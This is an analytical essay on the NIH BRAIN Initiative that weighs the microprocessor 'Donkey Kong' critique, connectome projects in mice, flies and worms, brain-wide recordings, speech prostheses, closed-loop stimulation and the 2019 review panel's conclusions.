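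Terrence Sejnowski, a member of the working group behind BRAIN 2025, called the comparison provocative but misleading. Brains have spare circuits that can take over when others fail, they respond differently to the same situation, and learning keeps changing their wiring. Sejnowski also said that the software in a brain is the hardware, unlike in a chip, where the two are separate. In Live Science's *'Donkey Kong' Smashes Neuroscientists in Thought Experiment* (2017), he proposed the converse experiment of using a logic analyser, which records digital signals and helps engineers reverse-engineer chips, on a brain, where it would fail completely.

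Jonas and Kording accepted most of these differences and warned against generalising too freely from chips. But they thought many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it is small and deterministic and an experimenter can access every part of it. They saw little reason to expect the same methods to reveal more in a brain.

I think the objection is strong against one of their conclusions and weak against another.

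The methods' failure to recover the chip's design is weak evidence about brains if the methods depend on something that brains have and chips lack. Jonas and Kording allowed, for instance, that tuning curves may suit brains better, because brain areas may be more strongly modular. The misleading results are harder to dismiss, because tuned units, coordinated patterns and regional rhythms all appeared in the chip, where they reveal almost nothing about function. This one counterexample, even if the chip is unlike a brain, is enough to show that finding these features in a brain doesn't establish that they matter there.

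Sejnowski's converse experiment also implies that neuroscientists would need some idea of what kind of computer the brain is before they could choose the right tool to study it. Engineers use a logic analyser on the chip because they already know that it is digital.

### Better experiments, better theories

Other critics thought the experiments were poor, and Jonas recalled being told that the paper had only shown he was a bad experimentalist. Starting up a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so the effects of damage are hard to interpret. Jonas and Kording agreed that lesions would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. They kept to whole games because neuroscientists can't make an animal use only one kind of computation. Experimenters can still come closer to isolating one computation in an animal than a video game does in the chip.

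Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), used the chip study to support studying behaviour first. They argued that it is very hard to work out what a system is doing from its parts, and much easier to start with the task it has to perform. Their example was the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists know its genome, cell types and wiring, but still can't fully explain how these produce its behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues accepted that technology was crucial, but thought neuroscientists had come to prefer questions their new techniques could answer.

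Jonas and Kording also left out a method that might have worked. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, pointed out that they never stimulated small groups of transistors and watched the effect. An experimenter who did this could learn how one transistor works, then a logic gate, then an adder, and use the wiring diagram to put the pieces together. Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues had already tried something similar in larval zebrafish. They filmed nearly the whole brain while the fish swam against a simulated current, then destroyed or stimulated small groups of cells chosen by their activity. Destroying cells usually changed the swimming slightly rather than stopping it, and in one area thought to be important for swimming, it made the fish swim more often.

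This is a good reply, because the BRAIN Initiative's plan called for this combination of recording, wiring maps and stimulation, while Jonas and Kording mostly tested one method at a time. But Benster's procedure works on a chip partly because an engineer knows where an adder begins and ends. As Benster acknowledged, nobody knows whether the brain divides into modules in the same way.

Jonas and Kording also conceded that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes that their study had enough data but lacked a prior theory of which structures do what. A small success in the fruit fly supports this. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* (2021) took up Jonas and Kording's challenge with a circuit of fewer than a hundred neurons that tracks which way the fly is facing. It combined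 the circuit's wiring with an existing theory, the ring attractor model, in which a bump of activity moves around a ring of cells as the animal turns. It then calculated the connection strengths that would make the circuit behave that way.

How well the methods did on the chip also depends on what counts as understanding. Jonas and Kording described the answer they wanted but set no score in advance, so a reader can't say how far short each method fell. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes a stricter test, in which someone understands a system to the extent that they can predict the smallest intervention that would make it behave in a different, chosen way. This is close to Lazebnik's repair test, and researchers could measure it. Such knowledge might be enough for a doctor, but a theorist would want more. Krakauer and colleagues would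 not accept the test, because they held that knowing how to change a system is different from understanding it.

### Artificial networks as test systems

The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay thought that artificial neural networks would make better test systems than a chip. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), she argued that a test system doesn't have to work like a brain, but must not violate the assumptions behind the method being tested. Artificial networks meet this condition for many methods because they consist of simple units that combine weighted inputs and work in parallel. As with the chip, researchers can record and alter every part of them. Lindsay and David Bau developed the case in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023).

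Nobody knows in advance what steps a trained network follows, which might seem to defeat the purpose of a test. Lindsay considered it an advantage, because researchers who already know the answer may read it into their results. Instead of comparing a result with a known design, they would use it to predict the outcome of a new experiment. Lindsay proposed four grades:

- the analysis produces nothing interpretable;
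- it offers an intuition, but nothing precise enough to act on;
- it suggests a specific new experiment;
- the experiment confirms the prediction.

Suppose a network has learned to read handwritten digits from noisy images, and an analysis separates its activity related to the digit from its activity related to the noise. If the analysis is right, deleting the noise-related activity should make the network read the digits more accurately. Lindsay wanted researchers to choose their methods and networks beforehand and publish every result, including failures.

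A method could earn the top grade and still explain little. For example, the analysis that found the chip's clock would earn that grade, because stopping the clock would stop the chip. Testing methods against a known design is therefore still useful for judging how much of a system they explain.

Earlier work on artificial neural networks supports the chip result on tuning. Several studies that Lindsay reviewed found that sharply tuned units mattered much less to a network's performance than neuroscientists' interest in tuning would suggest, and strong tuning sometimes went with worse performance. Because these networks resemble brains more than a processor does, the finding is harder to attribute to a poor analogy with the brain.

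Other researchers have run this kind of test on an artificial neural network instead of a chip. Researchers commonly judge a model of the brain by how well it reproduces neural recordings. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested this practice in *System Identification of Neural Systems*. They replaced the brain with a known artificial network and checked whether the usual comparisons could identify its architecture. The comparisons were unreliable, and their results depended partly on which images the researchers used.

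*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) uses a simulated zebrafish to score models separately on prediction and mechanism, which are easy to confuse. One set of scores measures how accurately a model predicts neural activity, including responses to a kind of stimulus absent from its training data. Another measures whether the model has recovered the simulation's true connections and its response to a brief perturbation. With a real fish, researchers can usually check only the predictions. AI researchers now also test their own interpretability methods against known answers.

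### What the chip can tell a funder

Jonas raised the BRAIN Initiative himself, telling Live Science that he questioned the value of the data such programmes would produce if nobody could make sense of them. But neither he nor Kording wanted neuroscientists to stop building instruments. In the 2017 question session, Jonas said that neuroscientists "really do need to step up our acquisition technology" and called wiring diagrams incredibly important. The chip study itself depended on a wiring diagram, which was needed to build the simulator.

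Kording favoured new ways to collect large data sets on anatomy or activity, but was less interested in applying one of them to the whole brain. He also objected to thousands of laboratories repeating the same measurement before anyone knew what it meant. His criticism applies more to large surveys than to the plan to build tools first.

Jonas and Kording had perfect data from the start, so their experiment tested the analyses, not the instruments. It shows that complete recordings and a complete wiring diagram don't explain a system by themselves, at least with the methods they tried. It doesn't show how much neuroscientists would gain by recording thousands of neurons instead of hundreds, or whether they would have found better methods without the larger recordings to practise on. The experiment is a good reason to ask whether the BRAIN Initiative spent too little on theory, but it can't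 show what more work on theory would have cost or what share of the budget theory should have received.

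## What the tools have explained and treated: case studies

Individual projects are more direct evidence for a funder than counts of neurons or citations. The best known are wiring maps in three animals, recordings from mice making decisions, and implants in patients. Several produced real findings, though NIH's BRAIN funding often paid for only part of the work.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

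In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and a record of the firing of all its neurons. The MICrONS project (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) has now produced a first draft of both, described in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025).

Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine filmed about 76,000 neurons in four visual areas of one mouse while it watched video clips and moving patterns. The Allen Institute then cut the same tissue into almost 28,000 slices, each 40 nanometres thick. The cutting took 12 days, and staff watched the machine around the clock in case it began to lose slices. Five electron microscopes photographed the slices over six months. At Princeton, artificial neural networks traced the cells and detected 524 million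 synapses.

The software traced dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's input, very accurately. It did worse on axons, the thin fibres that carry the output. After more than a million corrections, proofreaders had checked the axons of only 1,433 of about 84,000 neurons, and not all of those axons were complete. An axon takes 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader makes about 500 a week. At that rate, finishing the axons by hand in the larger of the map's two parts would take roughly 300 to 3,500 person-years. NIH's planners had estimated 10,000 person-years for a whole cubic millimetre, so software has reduced the work a great deal, but by much less than the 100-fold they wanted within five years.

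The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started MICrONS in the hope that the cortex would reveal better machine-learning algorithms, especially for learning from a few examples. At the launch in 2016, the mathematician David Mumford praised the project but doubted that its findings would transfer to artificial networks, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*. Jeffrey Lichtman, a neuroscientist on one of the project's teams, wasn't worried about the hypothesis being wrong. "There's no idea," he said. He wanted to look at the brain because it was complicated and nobody had seen it at this level of detail.

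Ngai wrote in the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* that the answer to IARPA's question was now closer to "yes". That seems generous, because the paper describing the map reports no learning algorithm taken from the mouse's wiring. Neural networks traced the cells and modelled their responses, so AI has so far contributed more to the map than it has gained from it.

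IARPA's $100 million paid for three teams with different methods, so it is not the cost of this map alone. The Allen Institute (2016) received $18.7 million for its part. GeekWire reported contracts of $21 million and $12 million for groups whose work did not lead to the published map. IARPA's total also leaves out what NIH added later. NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* (2025) credits both funders, and Ngai described NIH's part as co-funding and technical guidance. MICrONS is thus a BRAIN project in the broad sense, but IARPA, an intelligence agency, started it.

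### The wiring rule

In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used the map to test whether neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect across layers and visual areas. Earlier experiments had found this pattern, but mostly within one layer of the primary visual cortex. The team also asked whether similar neurons connect selectively or simply because they tend to be in the same place.

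The researchers started with 148 neurons whose axons proofreaders had corrected and extended. For each one, they sorted other neurons into three groups: those that received a synapse from it, those that came within five micrometres of its axon, close enough to connect, but had no synapse with it, and those in the same region that never came that close. They trained an artificial network to predict the mouse's neural responses, then compared pairs of neurons by correlating the network's predictions for them across 250 new video clips. Using the mouse's recorded responses instead gave the same overall result.

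Connected neurons were the most alike, followed by the near misses and then the rest. This order held within the primary visual cortex, within the higher visual areas, and for connections in both directions between them. Ding and colleagues also used the artificial network to separate what a neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. Axons tended to run close to neurons that matched in either way, but among neurons close enough to connect, only similarity in what they responded to made a synapse more likely.

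Only a dense map could have shown this, because it includes the connections that neurons could have made but didn't. But the rule is only a tendency. The correlation between two neurons' similarity and the size of their synapse was 0.032, so similarity accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in size. The evidence also comes from a single mouse.

It is still unclear what the rule does for vision. The mouse was dead before anyone knew its wiring, so nobody could remove the connections between similar neurons and see what changed. Ding and colleagues ran this test in an artificial network of 1,000 units trained to classify images. Training produced a similar wiring tendency, and removing connections between similar units reduced accuracy more than removing random connections of the same strength. This makes a role in vision plausible, but it is not direct evidence about the mouse.

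### Predicting what a fly does from its wiring

This kind of work is easier in flies than in mice because a fly cell type often consists of just a few neurons that behave much the same in every individual. Researchers can therefore map one fly and experiment on others. A mouse cell type includes a huge number of neurons that respond best to different stimuli, so the MICrONS team had to record neural activity and map the wiring in the same animal.

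The FlyWire project published the wiring of a whole adult fruit fly brain in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024). The map contains 139,255 neurons, 54.5 million synapses between them and more than 8,400 cell types. NIH calls FlyWire a BRAIN Initiative project, but others share the credit here too. The images came from an earlier project at Janelia, the tracing software from MICrONS, and fly laboratories and volunteers around the world helped teams at Princeton and Cambridge proofread the map.

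The map alone does not show how far signals travel through the fly's brain. Dorkenwald and colleagues estimated how signals might spread from the senses and found that almost every neuron in the central brain was reachable from any sense. Their analysis ignored whether each connection excites or inhibits. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* instead modelled the activity that the wiring would support, and found small groups of neurons with little effect on the rest of the brain. Experimenters will have to stimulate neurons in living flies to find out how far signals actually spread.

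Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested how much the wiring could predict about feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. Shiu and colleagues simulated every neuron in the map with the same simple rule. Without new input, a neuron's voltage leaks back towards its resting level. Each spike changes the voltage of a connected neuron by

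change in voltage = ± W × number of synapses

The sign depends on whether the first neuron's predicted transmitter excites or inhibits. W, the strength of a single synapse, is the same for every synapse and was the only number that needed tuning.

The researchers then used the model to predict which of 106 cell types would activate a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. They tested the predictions by switching on each type with light in living flies.

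| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis didn't move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types (95%), but always predicting no movement would have been right for 92. The stronger evidence is that 10 of its 11 positive predictions were correct, when only 14 of the types moved the proboscis. The details of the wiring mattered. With the real connection strengths, simulated sugar activated the motor neuron every time, but after Shiu and colleagues shuffled the strengths, it did so in only 1 of 100 simulations.

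The model's mistakes were informative too. It missed a cell type called Phantom, which probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. In the model, neurons are silent unless something excites them, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model also missed Usnea, which experiments had shown to be important for feeding. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea signals with neuropeptides, which act more widely than ordinary transmitters and don't appear in the wiring diagram. When they blocked a gene needed to make neuropeptides in those cells, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been switched off.

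Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the fly's motion vision in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They pieced together the wiring from several earlier maps of small parts of the visual system and assumed that it repeats across the eye. The resulting network had 45,669 neurons in 64 cell types. The wiring left 734 numbers unknown, such as how quickly each type responds and how strong its synapses are. The researchers set these by training the network to detect motion in film clips, without using any recordings of neural activity.

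Researchers trained 50 versions of the network and compared the ten best with results from 26 published studies. Those studies had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to light getting brighter or darker. The typical prediction across the ten networks was right for all 32. The networks also correctly identified the cells known to detect the direction of motion.

Lappalainen and colleagues then removed parts of their method to see what each contributed. Networks with the full wiring but random values for the unknown parameters still predicted light and dark preferences well, but predicted direction preferences poorly. Networks trained using only which cell types connect, without the detailed wiring, predicted activity poorly. The perfect score therefore depended heavily on the wiring, and predicting direction also required knowing the neural circuit's function.

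Both models worked on behaviours that fly researchers already understood fairly well, with known inputs and outputs. Predicting a function that nobody has measured is harder. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) attempted this for six cell types in the fly's visual system, and proposed from their connections that the cells help to recognise shapes. Recordings from those cells could test this proposal.

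### Where the worm's wiring misleads

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. If wiring were enough to predict how signals travel, it should be enough in this animal. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) tested this by using light to activate one neuron at a time, filming the worm's other head neurons, and recording which ones responded, how strongly and how soon. The atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons.

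Existing combinations of light-sensitive triggers and calcium indicators were poorly suited to an experiment on this scale, so the laboratory had to engineer a new strain of worm, which it describes in *TWISP*, before it could address the question.

The measured signals differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring. Part of the reason was again neuropeptides, which neurons can release outside synapses. When Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutant worms that have trouble releasing them, some of the signals disappeared, including some that had passed in under a second between neurons with no direct connection. The atlas also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did.

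Mitra thought that wiring and the physiology of single neurons together determine a brain's activity, and the worm research shows how much the physiology matters. It also supports BRAIN 2025's mix of methods, since neither the wiring diagram nor ordinary recordings would have revealed these signals. The atlas doesn't explain behaviour, but modellers can now test their work against it. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates the neurons that control crawling and compares their responses with the measured ones.

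### One decision in twelve laboratories

Before collecting data, the founders of the International Brain Laboratory chose to study how activity across the whole brain supports a simple decision. Their 2017 plan, *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience*, proposed that every laboratory train mice on the same task and record from agreed brain locations, with a second laboratory repeating each recording. They chose Neuropixels probes because one probe can reach several brain areas and time every spike.

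In the task, a striped pattern appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a small wheel to bring it to the centre. Sometimes the pattern is very faint. For long stretches it appears more often on one side, so a mouse can do better by combining what it sees with what it expects.

*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from twelve laboratories, which recorded from 279 brain areas in 139 mice. They counted 621,733 neurons, but many of these may be combined signals from several cells, and about 76,000 met the strictest standard. Activity related to the pattern appeared briefly in the visual areas, then built up in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain where activity also reflected the mouse's choice. Activity related to the coming movement and responses to the reward appeared almost everywhere.

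Researchers could compare these areas because every laboratory used the same task. With different tasks, they couldn't have told whether a difference came from the brain or the experiment. The map shows where information about a decision is present, but it doesn't establish where the brain makes the decision. The chip study found the same gap between tuning and function. To find out which areas the decision depends on, researchers would have to switch areas off during the task.

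The map also combines separate recordings, because each one covered only a few areas. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* uses the data to train a model that estimates activity in the areas a recording missed.

The Simons Foundation and Wellcome paid to start the laboratory, and NIH's BRAIN programme added a grant later. Other funders had also paid for the first Neuropixels probes, so the NIH programme supported this project but did not start it.

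The Allen Institute's privately funded survey of mouse vision was just as carefully standardised but gave the mice no task. They watched a fixed set of patterns, photographs and film clips, and many of their neurons responded to none of them. This showed how poorly the textbook account of visual neurons fits much of the mouse's visual cortex, but it gave little indication of what the unresponsive neurons were doing. They might have responded to other images, or only when the mouse had a use for what it saw.

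The comparison is only weak evidence for starting with a shared question, because the decision project also came later and recorded from far more of the brain. It hasn't explained how mice make decisions either.

### Turning attempted speech into text

The clearest benefit to patients so far comes from speech prostheses. Surgeons place electrodes on or in the part of the cortex that controls the mouth and throat. When the patient tries to speak, software estimates the most likely speech sounds, then uses a language model to turn them into words.

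The table combines figures from two reviews, *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* and *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, with the latest results from the University of California, Davis. Each group worked with one patient, and all the Davis results come from the same man. The error rate is roughly the share of words the system gets wrong.

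| Group and year | Vocabulary | Words a minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 50 | 62 | 9.1% |
| Stanford, 2023 | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| San Francisco, 2023 | 1,024 | 78 | 25% |
| Davis, 2024 | 125,000 | About 30 | 2.5% |
| Davis, 2026, speaking aloud | 125,000 | 31 | Under 1% |
| Davis, 2026, mouthing silently | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% |

For the large vocabulary, errors fell in three years from almost one word in four to about one in thirty, at a fairly similar speed. Natural conversation runs at about 160 words a minute. The patients and implants differed, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to better software.

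Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) reported the latest Davis results in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor control*. The patient is a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the neurons controlling movement. Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present. He wrote nearly two million words with it, talked with his family and kept a full-time job. His carers needed about 20 minutes a day to set it up.

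The system was less accurate in daily life than in the tests. The accuracy of over 99% was for prompted sentences read aloud, but the participant came to prefer mouthing words silently because it tired him less. The system got 53% of his everyday sentences completely right. His sentences averaged 10.7 words, so if errors fell at random, the 96.5% accuracy in the silent tests would have made about 68% of them perfect. He judged strictly and often ran several sentences together, which made a perfect score less likely. Card and colleagues also reported that 92% of sentences were at least mostly correct, but this includes the 13% that he corrected himself.

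This is strong evidence that the device works for him, but much weaker evidence about how well it would work for others. The device is still experimental, and its wires pass through the skin. The BRAIN Initiative deserves only part of the credit, because the electrode arrays and the BrainGate trials he joined are both older than it. BrainGate implanted its first patient in 2004.

The system's designers needed to know which part of the cortex to record from. The software learned the rest from examples, so the system didn't require an explanation of speech. Surprisingly, the man could also control a computer cursor by imagining hand movements, even though his electrodes were in the speech area. He did so about as well as people with electrodes in the hand area.

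### Stimulation for depression and trauma

Ordinary deep brain stimulation delivers a constant pattern of pulses through an implanted electrode. An adaptive device also records nearby brain activity and changes the stimulation when it detects a chosen signal. For depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), the early published results are striking but come from very few people.

*Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (2021) reports how Scangos and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco treated one woman. They first used temporary electrodes to find a signal that rose with her symptoms and a place where stimulation relieved them. The signal was in the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, and the place was in a region connected with reward. A permanent implant then stimulated the reward region whenever it detected the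 signal in the amygdala. Her depression eased quickly and later went into remission, but the report didn't compare her long-term improvement with a period of sham treatment.

Gill and colleagues tried a similar approach with two men in *A pilot study of closed-loop neuromodulation for treatment-resistant post-traumatic stress disorder* (2023). A slow rhythm in the amygdala grew stronger when the men saw unpleasant pictures, heard recordings about their own trauma, or had symptoms at home. After a year of stimulation triggered by slow activity in the amygdala, their symptoms had fallen substantially, though the study had no control group.

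NIH's BRAIN programme supported a slightly larger study of depression. In *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation* (2023), Alagapan and colleagues gave ten patients constant stimulation. Nine improved substantially within six months, though all ten knew they were receiving stimulation. Recordings from six patients showed a signal that tracked their recovery, which doctors might use to adjust treatment.

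Depression often improves when patients expect a treatment to work and see their doctors frequently. An earlier trial of constant stimulation in the same brain region randomly assigned 90 patients to real or sham treatment. After six months, 20% of those with real stimulation had responded, compared with 17% of those with sham stimulation. Small unblinded studies before that trial had looked very promising. The adaptive devices may do better, since they fit the treatment to each patient, but only a similar trial could show whether they do.

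Brain stimulation is much further along as a treatment for Parkinson's disease than for depression or PTSD. Doctors had used constant stimulation to treat Parkinson's for years before the BRAIN Initiative began, and US regulators approved an adaptive version in 2025. The results for depression and PTSD are a reason to run controlled trials.

### What these cases can show

Most of the successes began with existing knowledge or a hypothesis. Ding and colleagues had an old hypothesis about which neurons connect, the fly modellers knew what their neural circuits were for, and the designers of speech prostheses knew where to record. The researchers could also check whether they were wrong, for example by stimulating a fly's neurons or counting the words a prosthesis got wrong. This fits the chip study, in which complete data were hard to interpret without an idea of what to look for.

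MICrONS partly supports the opposite approach. Its funders had a broad aim, and one of its scientists was happy to have no hypothesis. The map proved useful for a question about wiring that was only part of its original purpose. A general tool can be useful in this way because other people bring their own questions to it. The tracing software was also useful to others, when FlyWire applied it to a different animal.

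But famous projects are a poor guide to how often such bets succeed, because people remember the ones that worked or were large enough to attract attention. Tools that nobody adopted and recordings that nobody could interpret rarely lead to a *Nature* paper. Even a long list of successes would not show what share of the programme's money led to an answer, or how many of the discoveries other funders would have paid for.

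A fairer test would be to pick grants at random from the programme's early years and have outside scientists check whether each project answered its question, whether it needed the new tool to do so, and who else funded it.

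## What official reviews and outside critics concluded

Nobody appears to have published such an audit, so funders have to rely on expert judgement. Most of the experts had a stake in the answer because they ran the programme, held its grants, or wanted more support for a different kind of neuroscience.

### How the 2019 panel worked

BRAIN 2.0 is the fullest review. Francis Collins convened a second working group for it in April 2018, led by Catherine Dulac of Harvard and John Maunsell of the University of Chicago. Sixteen of the group's 22 members were outside scientists and engineers, and the other six were officials from NIH and its partner agencies. Two of the scientists, David Anderson and Karl Deisseroth, had helped write BRAIN 2025, so they were assessing their own plan. Deisseroth was also a leading developer of optogenetics, one of the main methods under review.

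The panel held three public workshops and three open meetings, and twice asked for written comments. Two of the open meetings took place at the annual gatherings of BRAIN grant holders. Those were good places to learn what toolmakers need, but less suited to finding out whether the tools had changed how most neuroscientists work. A representative survey would have shown this better, but the panel did not report one.

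It was also early to judge the initiative. By the end of fiscal 2018, NIH had put nearly $1 billion into more than 550 projects, about a fifth of the $4.9 billion it expected to spend in total.

| Goal | The panel's verdict | What it found unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discovering diversity | "A model of success" | Ways to reach chosen cell types; an agreed definition of a type |
| 2. Maps at multiple scales | All major goals met | A safe, efficient way to trace which cells a neuron sends signals to |
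| 3. The brain in action | Good progress | Recording 1 to 10 million neurons; knowing how many are enough |
| 4. Demonstrating causality | Considerable progress | Control of single cells deep in the brain or in moving animals |
| 5. Fundamental principles | Many goals achieved | A full theory of any brain system |
| 6. Human neuroscience | "Poised for progress" | Networks for clinical research; data that other scientists can use |
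| 7. From BRAIN Initiative to the brain | As far along as expected | The panel set no specific goals |

The verdict on maps is the most favourable, but it can only refer to the short-term goals, because BRAIN 2025 also called for comparing wiring with behaviour in hundreds to thousands of animals. The panel reported that the time needed to trace cells in electron-microscope images had fallen 100- to 1,000-fold, but that figure describes only the automatic step. The MICrONS project later showed how much manual correction was still needed.

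The summary's optimistic statement about causality is hard to reconcile with the full chapter, in which the panel conceded that researchers had fully met none of the goals. The summary also omits the chapter's finding that experimenters could control about 100 cells independently while filming neural activity, which was BRAIN 2025's target for 2021. The panel responded by moving the later targets forward a year, to 1,000 cells in year six and 10,000 in year seven.

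The panel was more candid in its section on human neuroscience, where it called the lack of collaborative trial networks a missed opportunity and wrote that human data had not been collected as effectively as it should have been. It also thought that many academic scientists lacked the quality-control and regulatory skills needed for a medical device.

### "Awash in data"

The panel wrote in its introduction that neuroscientists were "awash in data" and that deciding what to do with the data and how to interpret them remained a major challenge. Its later chapters suggest that processing the data was a smaller problem than interpreting them. Software could sort the spikes from a 384-channel probe almost as fast as they arrived, and other programs could follow an animal's movements in ordinary video.

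Interpretation was further behind. The panel described the new scale of recording as an unanticipated success that had made interpretation more urgent, but others had partly anticipated this. Kording predicted in 2011 that the bottleneck would move from obtaining data to interpreting it, and Mitra's 2013 objection rested on a similar worry.

The panel's chapter on theory is the most useful part of the review for judging the tools-first plan. The panel credited the programme with many achievements in this area, but also admitted that neuroscientists "do not yet have a comprehensive theory of any specific brain system". Both statements can be true because BRAIN 2025 had put methods and knowledge under the same goal, and researchers had produced many of the methods for analysing data but far less of the knowledge.

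Theorists had made some progress with artificial networks. They train a network on a task like the one an animal performs, then analyze how it solves the problem. Networks with different internal settings often develop similar patterns of activity, which suggests that the task determines the solution. One study found that brief changes in the strength of synapses can hold a memory without persistent firing. This gives experimenters a mechanism to look for, but it doesn't show that brains use it. The panel noted that the networks rarely include the biological details of real neurons, and it warned against relying on a single theoretical approach.

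Some of the 2014 goals reappeared in 2019. BRAIN 2025 had asked for a detailed understanding of the mechanisms behind different forms of learning within five years, and the 2019 panel listed this as a short-term goal in almost the same words. BRAIN 2025 also expected nearly complete recordings from small animals to show how many neurons experimenters need to record. Researchers had such recordings by 2019, but the question was still largely open. The panel supported the programme, yet it acknowledged that the new instruments had not been enough and blamed the lack of a theory to guide the experiments.

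The panel wanted NIH to pay for more purely theoretical work. It found that support for theory outside brain imaging had been piecemeal and often available only alongside experiments. NIH had also not yet acted on an inexpensive proposal from BRAIN 2025 to send theorists into experimental laboratories for three to six months at a time. One of the panel's long-term goals was a complete computational theory of one small nervous system, such as that of a worm, fruit fly, larval zebrafish or hydra (a tiny freshwater relative of the jellyfish).

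### Whether the planned turn to discovery took place

The plan's second phase depended most on the seventh goal, which was to combine the new methods to answer questions about the brain. Combining them is itself an engineering problem, because the light that stimulates one set of neurons can interfere with the light used to film another, and electrical stimulation leaves false signals in a recording. The panel reported progress on these problems and expected that experimenters would soon be able to replay a natural pattern of activity into an animal's brain and see how its behaviour changed.

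Like BRAIN 2025, however, it gave only examples of what combined methods might do and described specific goals as unnecessary. A later reviewer can check how many cells an instrument records, but has no comparable list of questions the second phase was supposed to answer.

The panel's main suggestions were that NIH stay on its current path of supporting technology and the study of circuit components, fund several very large projects on the scale of the cell census, and keep a balance between individual laboratories and big teams. In the panel's ideal budget, technology would remain a priority until 2026, discovery research would grow through 2020, and data sharing, training and similar work would need more money throughout.

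This was a continuation of the first phase more than a turn away from it, and the panel itself said that its advice on the seven goals was no notable departure from BRAIN 2025. It offered five examples of large projects:

- tools for reaching a few hundred cell types in many species;
- an atlas of cell types across the whole human brain;
- a wiring diagram of a whole mouse brain;
- a treatment aimed at the faulty circuit behind one major symptom;
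- a study of how the brain retrieves and uses stored knowledge.

Two of the five are maps and one is a set of tools. Only the last, the memory study, starts from a question about how the brain works. NIH went on to launch versions of the first three. Ngai's 2024 list of the four large projects that would shape the initiative's future included those three and a programme on behaviour, but not the memory study.

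The panel argued for making a wiring diagram of the mouse brain. The work would require about 300,000 slices of brain and 20 to 30 electron microscopes, each with 100 beams, running for up to five years. The panel wrote that the map's ultimate success was not in question, but called its full implications for understanding brain function uncertain. These statements are consistent only if success means finishing the map. The panel's best argument was that biologists still use the worm's wiring diagram more than 30 years after its publication, often for purposes its makers could not have foreseen.

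Discovery research grew in other parts of the programme. NIH began funding it during the first phase and continued afterwards. By 2023 the programme had received at least $3.6 billion, and about $1 billion of that, roughly a quarter, had gone to the circuit grants that NIH's staff later evaluated. The 2024 cut closed some of these grants to new applicants.

The slow shift away from tool development can reasonably be defended, because many of the tools were unfinished in 2019 and a date chosen in 2014 was a poor reason to stop improving them. But neither panel had said what would show that the tools were good enough to make the shift.

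NIH's leaders welcomed the advice. In *Charting the Course for the Next Phase of the NIH BRAIN Initiative*, Koroshetz, Gordon and colleagues announced that Collins had accepted the report. The group, made up of directors of the institutes that run the programme and other senior NIH officials, called the programme's progress spectacular.

### The official accounts at ten years

The panel had advised NIH to review the second half of the programme after five years. NIH does not appear to have convened another outside panel. Instead, its own officials wrote the main assessments of 2024, while the programme was losing funding and asking Congress to restore it.

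Ngai, the programme's director, wrote a mostly celebratory article for its tenth anniversary, but admitted that "for the most part, we still do not understand the brain's underlying computational logic." Ngai also noted that the promising treatments with brain implants still had to be shown to work in larger trials.

In *BRAIN Initiative Celebrates 10-Year Anniversary*, an interview in the Society for Neuroscience's magazine *Neuroscience Quarterly*, Ngai named the cell inventories and the fly's wiring diagram as the main achievements, followed by speech prostheses and new brain-stimulation treatments. Asked about surprise findings, Ngai cited the depth of the information in the cell census and how quickly it had become possible to record thousands or even millions of neurons. Both are real achievements, but neither is a finding about how the brain works. When asked for insights into whole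 brain systems, Ngai mentioned research on how people form and retrieve memories, and brain signals that predict chronic pain and obsessive-compulsive disorder.

Ngai also said the cut led NIH to fund about 60% fewer BRAIN projects in fiscal 2024, a larger drop than in the budget.

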